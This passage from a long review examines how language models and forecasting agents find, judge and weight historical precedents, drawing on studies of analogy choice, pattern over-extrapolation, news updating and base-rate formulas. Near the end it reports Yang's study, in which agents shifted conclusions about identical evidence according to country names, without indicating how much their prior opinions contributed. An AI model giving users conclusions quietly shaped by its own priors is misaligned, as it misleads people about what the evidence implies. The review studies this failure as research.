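| Closest event in the pool | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Model picks from ten in the pool | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.60 |
| Direct question | 3.97 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 3.73 |
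| Ten proposals, then a choice | 3.74 | 3.81 | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Same, with four-part summaries | 4.14 | 3.92 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Self-reflection | 4.18 | 4.13 | 3.93 | 3.91 |

Analogies from the models' own knowledge scored 0.25 higher on average than those from the pool, probably because a fixed collection often contains no good match. Self-reflection scored highest in every column, and the history students also ranked it best when they compared GPT-3.5's answers under the four methods that didn't use the pool. But its lead was small. On events with no known analogy, GPT-3.5's 95% interval was 3.79 to 4.06 with self-reflection and 3.54 to 3.84 with the direct question, so the two overlap slightly.

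The criticism also contributed little. The critic sent candidates back for only about 10% of events and otherwise accepted something from the first set, even when the set was small. Most of the gain over the direct question came from the four-part summaries. When the team forced two rounds of criticism, GPT-3.5's score rose from 3.93 to 4.03, but five forced rounds lowered it to 3.85.

The models were worse at choosing analogous events than at proposing them. In all four columns, taking the closest event in the pool beat letting the model choose from the ten closest. Asking for one event directly also usually beat asking for ten and choosing among them. The team suspects that the long descriptions confused the models, which fits the benefit of the summaries and GPT-4's trouble with 30-sentence stories in AnaloBench. In a further comparison of models from Llama 2 7B up to GPT-4, all of them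 proposed useful candidates, but only the stronger ones also chose well among their own proposals.

Direct questioning worked well on famous analogies, but the history students ranked its answers poorly on the other events. The team attributes this to leakage. The prompts for all four methods also contained one of the famous answers, since they used COVID-19 and the Spanish flu as their worked example.

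### Similar is not the same as predictive

These scores measure how similar two events look to GPT-4 or to a history student. The team did not check whether knowing the older event would have helped anyone foresee the newer one, and it did not grade the reasons that models gave for their choices. A precedent can therefore score high and still predict nothing. For example, judges would surely call the 1918 influenza a close analogue of COVID-19, but the cities where influenza spread fastest were not reliably the ones where COVID-19 did.

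The design also gives the model the new event's outcome, which a forecaster would not have. The event's description includes the outcome, the instructions tell the model to consider outcomes when it looks for analogies, and the outcome carries one of the two largest weights in the score. In February 2020, people looked for precedents for COVID-19 to estimate its outcome, which nobody knew yet. A model that is very good at matching finished events might still be poor at matching an unfinished event with a finished one.

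A small change would turn the exercise into a test of foresight. The model would see only the topic and background of an event and use them to choose a precedent. The researchers would then check whether the results of the two events matched more often than those of two events drawn at random from the same category. They would need this comparison because many wars and epidemics end in similar ways, so some matches would occur by chance. The model would also have to be unfamiliar with the newer event, which rules out nearly everything in a collection of famous historical events.

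Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, did score analogues against real outcomes, but the analogues were earlier stretches of a data series, such as a past period when a number moved in a similar way, rather than historical events. The test used yes-or-no questions in the style of ForecastBench, a benchmark for forecasting systems. Analogues gave the best forecasts for some sources of questions, while market prices, crowd forecasts or cautious default answers did better for others. Wang therefore wrote a rule that chooses a method for each question based on features such as how much history is available and whether a market price exists. A version that kept adjusting to resolved questions had the best average Brier score of Wang's rule-based systems over 16 later rounds, though the gain was modest.

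Historical analogues can therefore improve a forecast when the question has a long record. An unprecedented event has no such record, so a rule like Wang's would presumably lead forecasters away from analogues when they have little else to use.

### One event, two descriptions

The precedent a model finds also depends on how the new event is described. *Past Meets Present* tested GPT-3.5 with two descriptions of each of several controversial events. For the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the model chose the storming of the Bastille in 1789 when the description presented the crowd as people defending democracy against an unfair election, and the Reichstag fire of 1933 when it presented them as rioters trying to overturn a legitimate one. The model compared the 2020 campaign to topple statues to the civil rights movement under one description and to China's Cultural Revolution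 under the other.

Precedents like these led to different outcomes. The fall of the Bastille helped start a revolution, while the Reichstag fire gave Hitler's government a pretext for suspending civil liberties. A forecaster who used either one as a guide would be relying on a political judgement that was already in the description before the search began. The model did not always change its answer when the description changed. It compared Edward Snowden's leaks with the Pentagon Papers whether the text called Snowden a defender of privacy or a traitor.

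The team picked these few cases for being contentious, so they can't be used to estimate how often the wording matters. They do suggest that a forecaster could describe an event in several ways and check whether the same precedent comes back. Snowden would still be matched with the Pentagon Papers, but the precedent for the Capitol attack would change, so the forecaster would know that the comparison depends on a disputed reading of the event.

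### Rejecting the wrong precedent

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* that a false analogy may do at least as much damage as a missed one. They cite Kodak, which prospered by selling cameras and film the way Gillette sold razors and blades, but later went wrong by treating digital images as if they were film. They also cite Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, which saw Netflix as another way of renting DVDs. Their experiment tests whether people and models can tell sound analogies from false ones.

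Gick and Holyoak's tumour experiments tested whether people would use a helpful story, but not whether they could choose between rival ones. Sen and colleagues therefore gave each participant two stories and then one of two problems. The first story was the tumour problem and its converging-beams solution. In the second story, sailors who survived shipwrecks report that dolphins pushed them to safety. Biologists later discover that dolphins playfully push swimmers in every direction, and only the sailors who happened to reach land came home to tell the story.

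In the first problem, sea transport has become too expensive for a factory in a coastal city, and neither the roads nor the railway can carry all of its supplies. The solution is to split the supplies over several routes, like the beams. In the second problem, a company offers a voluntary training course that employees can leave at any time. Those who finish report a 23% rise in productivity, so the company makes the course compulsory, and average productivity falls by 8%. The explanation is that the 23% figure left out the people who disliked the course and dropped out of the pilot, just as the dolphin stories left out the unlucky sailors.

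The participants were 199 students at a French business school and eight models, among them GPT-4, DeepSeek V3 and the small Mistral 7B. Three of the models (o3-mini, Grok 3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Each model answered each problem 16 times with a hint and 16 times without one, for a total of 512 answers. The hint was that one of the stories could help, but it didn't specify which.

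The reasoning models solved the problems much more often than the students did. With the hint, 4 of 46 students solved the factory problem and 17 of 46 solved the training problem, while the reasoning models solved 60% to 100%. GPT-5, which was not one of the eight models, judged whether each answer used the right causal pattern, and its judgments largely agreed with an earlier round of human marking.

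A correct solution does not prove that the solver used a precedent. In the 2025 version of the study, which tested only GPT-4, Puranam and colleagues found that the model explained the training problem correctly in 14 of 15 runs without a hint. It never reported using the dolphin story, and probably already knew that judging by survivors is misleading. A forecaster might also do well by applying a general principle like this rather than drawing on a past case.

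### Precision and recall

To study the choice itself, the researchers asked which story each participant had used. They then calculated *precision*, the share of the analogies someone used that were right, and *recall*, the share of the available right analogies that they used. Someone who uses one right analogy and misses many others has perfect precision but very poor recall.

The radiation story is the right analogy for the factory but not for the training course. The 2025 version of the study gives these counts for participants who had received the hint.

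| | Used it when right | Ignored it when right | Used it when wrong | Ignored it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | 15 | 0 | 14 | 1 |

The students used the story 18 times, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.67. It was the right story 46 times, so their recall was 12/46, or 0.26. GPT-4 had a precision of 15/29, or 0.52, and a recall of 15/15, or 1. On the dolphin story, the students had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39, and GPT-4 had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.

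GPT-4 had perfect recall, but it used the stories almost every time, whether or not they fitted. It used the radiation story in every run where it fitted and in 14 of the 15 where it didn't. Each story was right for half of the runs, so a program that always reported using both, without reading the problems, would also have a recall of 1, with a precision of 0.50. The students missed most of the good matches, but they were twice as likely to use the radiation story when it was right as when it was wrong, and three times as likely with the dolphin story. They could tell the cases apart to some extent, while GPT-4 showed almost no sign that it could.

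The 2026 study found a similar pattern in most of the other models. With the hint, their recall was close to 1, except for Mistral 7B, which scored zero on both precision and recall. Sen and colleagues suggest that the models treated the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy even if none fit. Without the hint, most models scored close to zero on both measures, while the students' precision was at least 0.4 and their recall was low.

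The reasoning models did better. With the hint, their precision was as high as 0.9, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 for people, and their recall remained perfect. Unlike GPT-4, they distinguished between the stories. All eight models are now old, and the three reasoning models were small or cheap versions even in 2025, so current models may well be more precise.

### Errors that are hard to see

The researchers also sorted the misapplied analogies by type. Some rested on surface similarity. GPT-4 used the dolphins to recommend that the factory explore underwater drones for moving goods, and one student suggested sustainable transport inspired by sea animals. Others relied on a structure that made sense but was the wrong one. A typical answer compared splitting a beam into smaller beams with splitting the training course by department, and concluded that one size does not fit all. That is reasonable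 advice about training, but it does not explain why the pilot had looked so successful.

Errors of the second kind made up 50% to 100% of the reasoning models' mistakes. The other models were more prone to surface errors, which accounted for up to 80% of their mistakes on the training problem. Sen and colleagues warn that the reasoning models' wrong analogies are internally coherent and so may convince people. Progress in reasoning may therefore make errors rarer but harder to spot. Readers can easily see that dolphins have nothing to do with freight, but they have to check the argument about departments against the facts of the problem.

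### Should models collect and people judge?

Sen and colleagues propose that models gather many candidate precedents and people decide which of them fit. They would adjust this division of labour according to which kind of error does more harm. In a fast-moving crisis, where missing a useful precedent is the greater danger, the models' broad search is valuable. Before a major, irreversible investment, human judgement should dominate. The idea is attractive because the strengths of models and people seem complementary.

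The experiment gives less support than it first appears to for using models to collect precedents. The students were given both stories, so the experiment did not measure whether models can find precedents that people would not think of, which is the main reason to use them as collectors. The students were also already in the position the proposal would put them in, with two candidates and a hint to use one, and they still failed to use the radiation story in 34 of the 46 cases where it was right. There is little reason to expect a different result if a model had supplied the same two stories.

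People might do better if a model proposed one specific comparison and asked them to accept or reject it, because judging a stated analogy is easier than working out how to apply one. They might also do worse, by deferring to a fluent explanation. Sen and colleagues did not test how people judge a model's analogies, and they list this as the natural next study. The students they tested were novices, and experienced managers or historians may judge better.

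Searching more widely for precedents also lowers precision if it brings in a larger share of bad candidates. In the experiment, each story was right half the time. Suppose instead that a model gathers 100 candidates, of which 5 are sound, and that a person accepts them as often as students used the radiation story, 26% of the time when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. The person will accept about 1 sound precedent and 12 unsound ones, so precision will fall from 0.67 to about 0.1. A reasoning model that had perfect recall and a precision of 0.9 in the experiment would accept all 5 sound precedents and about 11 unsound ones, for a precision of about 0.3. These figures are only illustrative, because some real candidates are more tempting than others, but they show why a longer list needs much stricter screening.

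In this comparison, the better reasoning models were at least as good as the students at rejecting wrong stories and far better at accepting right ones, so accuracy isn't an obvious reason to give a person the final say. There are other reasons to keep people involved, such as responsibility for the decision.

Sen and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which people and models find and assess precedents separately, then compare their conclusions. This would preserve people's skill at recalling cases and stop a model's list from narrowing their thinking at the outset, as the fortress story narrowed the thinking of Gick and Holyoak's students. Disagreements would show which comparisons need the most scrutiny.

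Whoever judges the comparisons could ask for the causes behind each one. Sen and colleagues suggest showing managers a diagram of the causal steps in each case. For the training course, the diagram would show that some employees chose to leave, so the pilot group was made up of those who liked the course, which made the average misleading. A reviewer who looked for the same steps in the radiation story would not find them, even if the advice about departments sounded sensible. The method works less well for historical events, where experts may disagree about what the steps were.

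The experiment also counted every analogy as either right or wrong, which Sen and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification, since analogies in real decisions fit to varying degrees. For example, a forecaster can rely heavily on the 1918 influenza when judging whether a second wave will come, but give it very little weight when predicting which cities the disease will hit hardest.

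## Noticing when a precedent no longer holds

A precedent that fits an event at first can stop fitting before the event ends. The 1918 influenza was a sensible guide to COVID-19 while almost nobody was immune, but as vaccination and infection built immunity, forecasts based on 1918 deserved less and less weight. A precedent supports a forecast only while the causes of the earlier outcome persist. A forecaster therefore has to identify those causes, check whether they are still present, and decide how much any change should move the probability.

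Forecasters can hold on to a precedent too long or drop it too early. Something has always changed since the last time, so a forecaster who drops the precedent at every difference will discard useful base rates. Noticing a change improves a forecast only if the forecaster also judges its importance correctly. Suppose that patterns of a certain kind continue in 90 cases out of 100. A forecaster who always gives 90% will have a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). A second forecaster looks for signs of a break and sees them in 14 cases, 5 of which turn out to be breaks. If this forecaster says 30% in those 14 cases and 94% in the others, the score is 0.096, slightly worse than the first forecaster's. Saying 64% in the 14 cases, which is how often the pattern continued there, gives 0.079.

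### Agents that trusted a finished pattern

The clearest examples of relying on a precedent for too long come from *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a blog post by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. The post reviews failed forecasts by agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and other models. In its examples, which come from the backtest question set BTF-2, some agents relied on a pattern after the reason for it had gone.

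One question was whether the EU Council would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Council had already amended them in February, April, July and September that year, and the agent gave a 95% probability in both runs. The Council adopted nothing that qualified until March 2026. The squared error was 0.90, compared with 0.25 for an answer of 50%.

The Council had made regular amendments because it was working all year towards an external deadline in mid-October. The September package, a comprehensive overhaul, completed that work and left the Council no remaining reason to act before the new year. The agent found both the package and the deadline, and noted that the package might reduce the need for further action. It then dismissed the point because a pause of several months "contradicts established patterns".

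The agent found the right facts and noticed the change but gave it almost no weight. Even the pattern of past amendments did not justify 95%. If amendments came at random at that year's average rate of four rounds in nine and a half months, the chance of at least one more in two and a half months would be about 65%. An agent can reach 95% only by treating the past dates as a schedule that someone still intends to follow.

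A second question was whether Argentina's official exchange rate would fall by at least 8% between 15 October and the end of 2025. The peso had moved 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave this an 85% probability. The agent mentioned a midterm election six days away, with the incumbent ahead, but did not consider that a good result for the government would probably strengthen the currency. The peso rose by roughly 10% the day after the election and ended the year down about 5%.

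The third question was whether at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. No mayoral election had reached that figure since 2001, so the agent estimated a 25% chance. But the earlier races had been uncompetitive, and the city's closed primaries had shut out about 1.4 million voters. In 2025 an independent candidate set out to win those voters, and primary turnout had already matched that of recent general elections. About 2.2 million people voted in the general election.

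In all three cases the agent extended a series of dates or numbers and gave too little weight to a reason why the series might change. The pattern it followed in the peso forecast was only five days old, so trusting history too much does not quite explain that forecast.

FutureSearch's author chose these three cases from failed forecasts, knowing how each had turned out. The author has seen this error more often than its opposite but gives no counts. When an agent rightly ignores a supposed reason for change, its forecast succeeds and nobody reviews it. The cases show that a strong agent can make this mistake, but not how often it does.

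### Growth that capable models extend too far

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) measured a related error in about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure made them peak and decline. Each model saw only the rising part, as unlabelled numbers, and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. It gave a range of values with probabilities, and the scoring covered the whole range, so a model lost points if its upper estimates were far above the outcome.

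More capable models made worse forecasts. The rank correlation between general capability and accuracy was −0.62, where −1 would mean that each step up in capability brought a worse forecast. The correlation reversed to +0.61 when the series rose in a straight line before dropping, so sudden drops alone did not cause the problem. The more capable models were better at recognising exponential growth, and they raised their upper estimates to follow it.

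The same thing happened with real data. Merrill and colleagues used records of 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine, without selecting them by severity. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41), when most outbreaks had passed their peak.

One of Claude Opus 4.6's answers closely resembles the sanctions case. When forecasting Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989, the model noted that a currency reform could stabilise them, then wrote "But following the trend" and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high. The models did know about such crises, since they identified them correctly in 46 of 48 direct questions. Naming the country and start date removed the problem for COVID-19, but that may be due to leakage, as the models had probably read how the pandemic went.

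The researchers set reasoning models to their lowest effort for the epidemics and the historical data, and newer models may do better. But in a separate strategy-game test, the error was stronger among models that reasoned normally. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game. Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no questions, so they would not reveal this failure.

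### A war that outgrew its precedent

More encouraging evidence comes from the Middle East war of 2026, which had a recent precedent. According to *Polyscene* (2026), Israel struck Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar the next day, and a ceasefire followed a day later. When American forces gathered in the region in February 2026, the June war was a reason to expect another short, contained exchange.

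In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether models would follow that precedent. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, including the first US and Israeli strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the appointment of a new Iranian supreme leader. For each moment they wrote three to five checkable questions, 42 in all. Five models received news that 12 outlets had published before that moment, then gave an analysis and a probability. The pool of articles grew from 158 to 1,787. The war began after all five models' training cutoffs.

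When the strikes began on 28 February, several models argued that the June 2025 war was a poor guide. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called this the "June 2025 Template" problem. It reasoned that the American strike in June had been a one-off, and that Iran had responded weakly because its leaders feared total war, a fear they lost after surviving the attack. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made much the same argument. On this account, the June war removed the cause of Iran's restraint, and forecasters need to look for this kind of change.

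Some models still used the June precedent when asked whether Iran would retaliate at all. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 cited it as evidence that Iran would, since Iran had fired back then even when badly weakened. GPT-5.4 cited the damage from June as a reason Iran might limit its response. All five models put the probability of retaliation between 80% and 95%, and Iran did retaliate.

The models' probabilities were more cautious than their written reasoning. Li and colleagues scored each answer by how close its probability came to the outcome. The war did widen, so the scores imply that the models had put the chance of a broader military campaign at between 65% and 85%. Claude's argument against the June template was the most explicit and supported a higher probability than the 65% it gave, which was the same as GPT-5.4's.

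### Results by theme

The score was one minus the average gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Score = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − oᵢ|

A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5. The five models averaged 0.72.

| Theme | Questions | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of target | 13 | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.74 |
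| Oil, gas and shipping | 9 | 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Leadership and political signals | 7 | 0.67 | 0.55 to 0.78 |

Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards exaggerated confidence. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.58 by reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor bold models, and they treat the differences between themes as more informative than those between models.

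The models did best on economic questions, where one event leads to the next in a fairly predictable way. For example, they predicted that the halt in Qatar would raise gas prices and send importers looking for other suppliers. They did worse where the answer depended on what a government intended. They scored lowest, 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. On average they put the probability at 82%, but Iran had not withdrawn by the researchers' cutoff date.

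The models also differed in how much weight they gave to diplomatic signals. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, all of them put the probability of an American attack at 75% or higher. They were also asked whether the United States could put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. Omani mediators had reported progress in talks, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave this enough weight that their scores imply forecasts of 60% and 65%. Claude's forecast was about 36%, on the grounds that so large a deployment had created its own momentum and that the United States would lose credibility by backing down. Gemini's forecasts of 75% for an attack and 65% for putting diplomacy first are hard to reconcile, although the word "could" in the second question leaves some room for both.

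Gemini also gave too much weight to political rhetoric about Britain's role. In the news, Nigel Farage and other politicians were loudly calling for Britain to join the attack, and Gemini's forecast was 65%. Claude's forecast was 18%, based on Britain's decision to stay out of the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf. Britain had not joined directly by the cutoff.

With only nine economic questions and seven political ones, each answered once by each model, the study supports a rough comparison but can't establish a general difference between the two fields. Questions had at least a week to resolve, which is short for something like leaving a treaty, so some answers counted as wrong could later have become right. The researchers relied mainly on reading the responses and choosing representative passages, and they describe the scores as supporting evidence.

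Claude also seems to have seen some later news. In its answer about retaliation, written as of the first strikes, it reported that Iranian missiles had already hit US bases in five countries. It also named the new supreme leader, whose appointment the study dates to 3 March. This may have happened because outlets often update articles without changing the date. Claude's 95% on that question is therefore weak evidence of foresight.

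### Reading about a break and working it out

The war study and the FutureSearch cases seem to conflict. One likely reason is that commentators on the war had already argued that the precedent no longer held. Claude's answer quotes an analysis in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft saying that the June war had "liberated Iran from its own fear of total war". Gemini's answer also attributes the quoted phrase "paralyzing caution" to reports. In the sanctions case, FutureSearch mentions no article arguing that the amendments would stop. The agent had to work that out from a deadline and the contents of a legal package, and it came close to the answer but didn't rely on it.

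This comparison is an inference from two sets of examples, and neither study tested it. Another possible explanation is that the models tend to expect more to happen. That tendency would have made them right about the war, which widened, and wrong about the sanctions, which paused. It would also fit their high forecast for Iran leaving its nuclear commitments, but not the New York election, where the agent expected too few voters.

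Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing the articles. They could remove every analysis of the June precedent from the war news and see whether models still reject it. They could also add to the sanctions question a short commentary arguing that the Council had finished its work. If the forecasts moved sharply in both cases, models would be depending on other people to notice that a precedent no longer holds.

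Such dependence on published arguments would limit what models add, because a model would be most useful where nobody has yet pointed out that the old pattern is over. Experts wrote a great deal about the Iranian leadership before the war, but few people write about the timing of amendments to EU sanctions. Choosing well among published arguments still takes skill, since the February news also contained plenty of reasons to expect a deal.

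### Revising a forecast as news arrives

Precedents often weaken gradually as news comes in, so a forecaster has to keep adjusting. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tests this with EvolveCast, a benchmark of 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and a related news item. Each model gave one probability without the news and another with it. The paper compares the difference with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

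The models often changed their forecasts in the wrong direction or not at all. They matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or still) at most 35% of the time. When the team asked only for the direction, without probabilities, the best model reached 49%. Larger models tended to answer "still". Giving models all the news since the question opened, instead of only the latest item, usually made the larger ones worse, and showing them the crowd's forecast did not help. Yuan and colleagues concluded that models often identify the direction the news supports but change their forecasts far too little.

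There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The models were very small even for 2025, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and they rated likelihood on a scale of 1 to 10, so they could not express a move from 60% to 65%. The main measure of the size of a change was the squared gap between the model's change and the crowd's, which doesn't show whether the model moved too little or too much. Jhang (2026) also notes in *Hearsay or Fact?* that the main results do not directly compare the sizes of the two changes.

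Jhang tested how newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, change their probability estimates after reading one new sentence. People had already labelled whether each sentence should raise or lower the estimate. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water festival nearby should make rain less likely. In all 15 set-ups, the estimates moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. They usually moved less when the prompt introduced the sentence with "Someone said that". The data don't include a correct size for each change, so Jhang doesn't claim that the models move too much or too little. The experiment also gave the models the one relevant fact, which a forecaster has to find among thousands.

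Agents that follow the news for months face a harder task. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and let agents revise their forecasts on 330 questions as articles appeared. The best agent, GPT-5.5, gave the right answer as its top choice 24.8% of the time. The questions were open-ended, so guessing would score close to zero. GPT-5.5 got 31.2% when it was instead asked each question afresh, one day before its answer was due.

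An agent's earlier forecast can apparently hold it back as an outdated precedent does. The researchers tested this by starting every agent from the poor forecasts of the weakest one. All of the agents ended up scoring worse than if they had made no forecasts, even though they were told that their forecasts were scoring badly. The agents also tended to treat their earlier notes as established facts. Part of the gap between 24.8% and 31.2% has a simpler explanation, since an agent answering one question at a time can give it full attention. GPT-5.5 did sometimes revise well. On the race to become Nepal's prime minister, its forecasts followed those of the prediction market Polymarket with a short lag, which was partly due to the agent's lack of access to social media.

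*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with market prices at several dates during each of 230 events. The models searched for news afresh on each date, so earlier forecasts could not influence later ones. Their average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of each event to 0.606 in the last third. (Lower is better, and this version sums the squared errors across all possible answers, so it can exceed 1.) The market improved from 0.597 to 0.438, about two and a half times as much. Traders may have had information that was missing from the news archive, but the models also seem to have learned less from what they read.

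Scores improved mostly when there was new evidence. The average score improved by 0.007 between dates with the least new evidence and by 0.071 between those with the most. Carrying notes from one date to the next helped six models and hurt the other six, so earlier conclusions do not always hurt performance.

### Too much weight on recent data

Other experiments have found models too responsive to new evidence rather than too cautious. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that models choosing which experiments to run overreacted to new results, and that the first results mostly overwrote their earlier beliefs. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B saw 40 past values of a number series and then forecast it over 40 rounds. It overreacted to recent values, most strongly when the changes were temporary. People given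 the same task had also overreacted.

These results can be consistent with the sanctions case. Models respond strongly to recent measurements, as they did to the five-day slide in the peso. They seem to respond much less to a reason that has not yet affected the numbers, such as an expired deadline or a coming election. If this interpretation is right, telling a model to update more would not fix the problem, because it might only follow the latest figures more closely. A better instruction would be to ask what has been producing the pattern and whether that cause is still present.

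*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) tested an agent that records something similar. After every search, the agent rewrote a short summary of its current probability, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. On 400 backtest questions, this improved Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 2.0, on a 100-point scale based on the Brier score. GPT-5.4 did not improve. The summary requires an agent to write down evidence against its forecast, but the Opus 4.6 agent had already done that with the September package before giving 95%.

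## Turning precedents into a probability

After finding suitable precedents and checking that they still apply, a forecaster must turn them into a probability. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on the forecaster's judgment about which cases to count and how much weight to give each one.

### Events that have never happened

Suppose a country has had no military coup in 60 years, and someone asks how likely one is next year. Dividing 0 by 60 gives 0%, which is too confident, because a first time is always possible. The usual repair is the *rule of succession*, which comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

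Probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of years with a coup and n is the total number of years. With no coups in 60 years, the rule gives 1/62, or about 1.6% a year. It assumes that every yearly rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the record, which has the same effect as adding two imaginary years, one with a coup and one without. Under the same assumption, the chance of at least one coup in the next m years, after n years with no coups, is m/(n + m + 1). Over a decade, that is 10/71, or 14%.

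The starting assumption is questionable, since few people would think a yearly rate of 90% as plausible as one of 1%. Another standard version adds half an imaginary year with the event and half a year without it, which gives 0.5/61, or 0.8%, about half the earlier estimate. When an event has never happened, the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

A wider reference class brings in more data, but it can move the answer much further. The counts below are invented.

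| Reference class | Years of history, summed over countries | Coups | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country alone | 60 | 0 | 1.6% |
| Its region (10 countries) | 600 | 24 | 4.2% |
| Stable democracies (25 countries) | 1,500 | 2 | 0.2% |

The highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest. The starting assumption matters little for the region, where the alternative gives 4.1%. But the extra data can't show whether this country is more like its neighbours or more like other stable democracies, which is a judgement about structural similarity. A first coup is also new only to this country, and choosing a reference class is harder when even the closest cases are loose matches.

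The instructions for the forecasting agent in *AlphaBet* (2026) use a different formula, which turns k past events in n years into a probability of 1 − exp(−kt/n) for the next t years. This formula gave about 65% for another round of EU sanctions amendments, where the Claude agent had forecast 95%. But if k is zero, it gives exactly 0%, however short the record. The instructions also prohibit computing with invented inputs, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". The same warning applies to any formula that weights historical cases.

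### Weighting the cases

Loose precedents rarely deserve equal weight. One way to allow for this is to give each case a weight w between 0 (irrelevant) and 1 (as good as a past instance of the same event), and to use the weights in Laplace's rule:

Probability = (1 + sum of weights of cases where it happened) / (2 + sum of all weights)

This version is illustrative, not an established forecasting method. Suppose two forecasters want to know whether a border crisis will lead to war. They consider the same four past crises and agree on how each ended, but disagree about which ones resemble the new crisis.

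| Past crisis | Led to war? | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | No | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | Yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| D | No | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Forecast** | | **65%** | **35%** |

The first forecaster calculates (1 + 1.6)/(2 + 2.0), and the second calculates (1 + 0.4)/(2 + 2.0). With equal weights, both would have said 50%. Their forecasts differ only because of the weights, so the formula's result is only as good as the similarity judgements used to set them.

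Missing cases can also distort the forecast. Suppose the first forecaster has forgotten six crises that ended quietly, each deserving a weight of 0.5. Adding them lowers the forecast from 65% to 2.6/7, or 37%. People probably remember crises that became wars more easily than those that ended quietly, and a model that lists the most famous cases would make the same mistake.

When no precedent fits, the weights approach zero and the formula's answer approaches 50%, which is far too high for most unprecedented events. A forecaster could replace the two imaginary cases with a general base rate. If 5% of border crises lead to war, the 1 in the formula becomes 0.1, and the two forecasts fall to 42.5% and 12.5%, still 30 points apart.

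Current AI agents choose such weights themselves, and they don't base them on the evidence alone. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 843 synthetic records of historical analogues, expert assessments and military simulations. The agents had to judge whether an attacker had more than a 50% chance of decisive success in a 2028 conflict. The sources disagreed, so the agents had to decide how much to trust each one and whether to use only recent analogues.

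Yang kept the numbers identical and changed only the names. The agents concluded "yes" most often when the conflict was between Turkey and Cyprus, less often when it was between unnamed states, and least often when it was between China and Taiwan. Their probability estimates followed the same order, as had their beliefs when Yang asked about the conflicts beforehand. Yang acknowledges that background knowledge is a legitimate part of a forecast, but a user who wants to know what a set of precedents implies may instead get the agent's prior opinion, with no indication of how much it contributed. The analogues were one of three sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the weights on past cases.

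### Why average scores hide errors on rare events

Forecasters can't easily learn good weights for precedents by trial and error, because the Brier score penalizes errors on rare events only lightly. Suppose the true chance of an event is 10%. A forecaster who says 2% has an expected score of 0.1 × (1 − 0.02)² + 0.9 × 0.02², or 0.096, which is only slightly worse than the 0.090 expected for a forecaster who says 10%.

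The *logarithmic score* is more sensitive. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better. For the forecast of 2%, the expected score is 0.1 × (−ln 0.02) + 0.9 × (−ln 0.98).

| Forecast when the true chance is 10% | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 2% | 0.096 | 0.409 |

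A fivefold underestimate therefore worsens the Brier score by 7% and the logarithmic score by 26%. On any single question, the 2% forecaster has a 90% chance of getting the better score, because the event usually doesn't happen. The expected gap in scores would reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for telling a difference from luck, after about 225 independent questions of this kind with the Brier score and about 145 with the logarithmic score. In a tournament of 300 questions, 30 such errors would raise the average Brier score by only 0.0006.

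The logarithmic score, however, gives a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty if the event happens. An agent that used the *AlphaBet* formula on an event with no past instances would risk that penalty.

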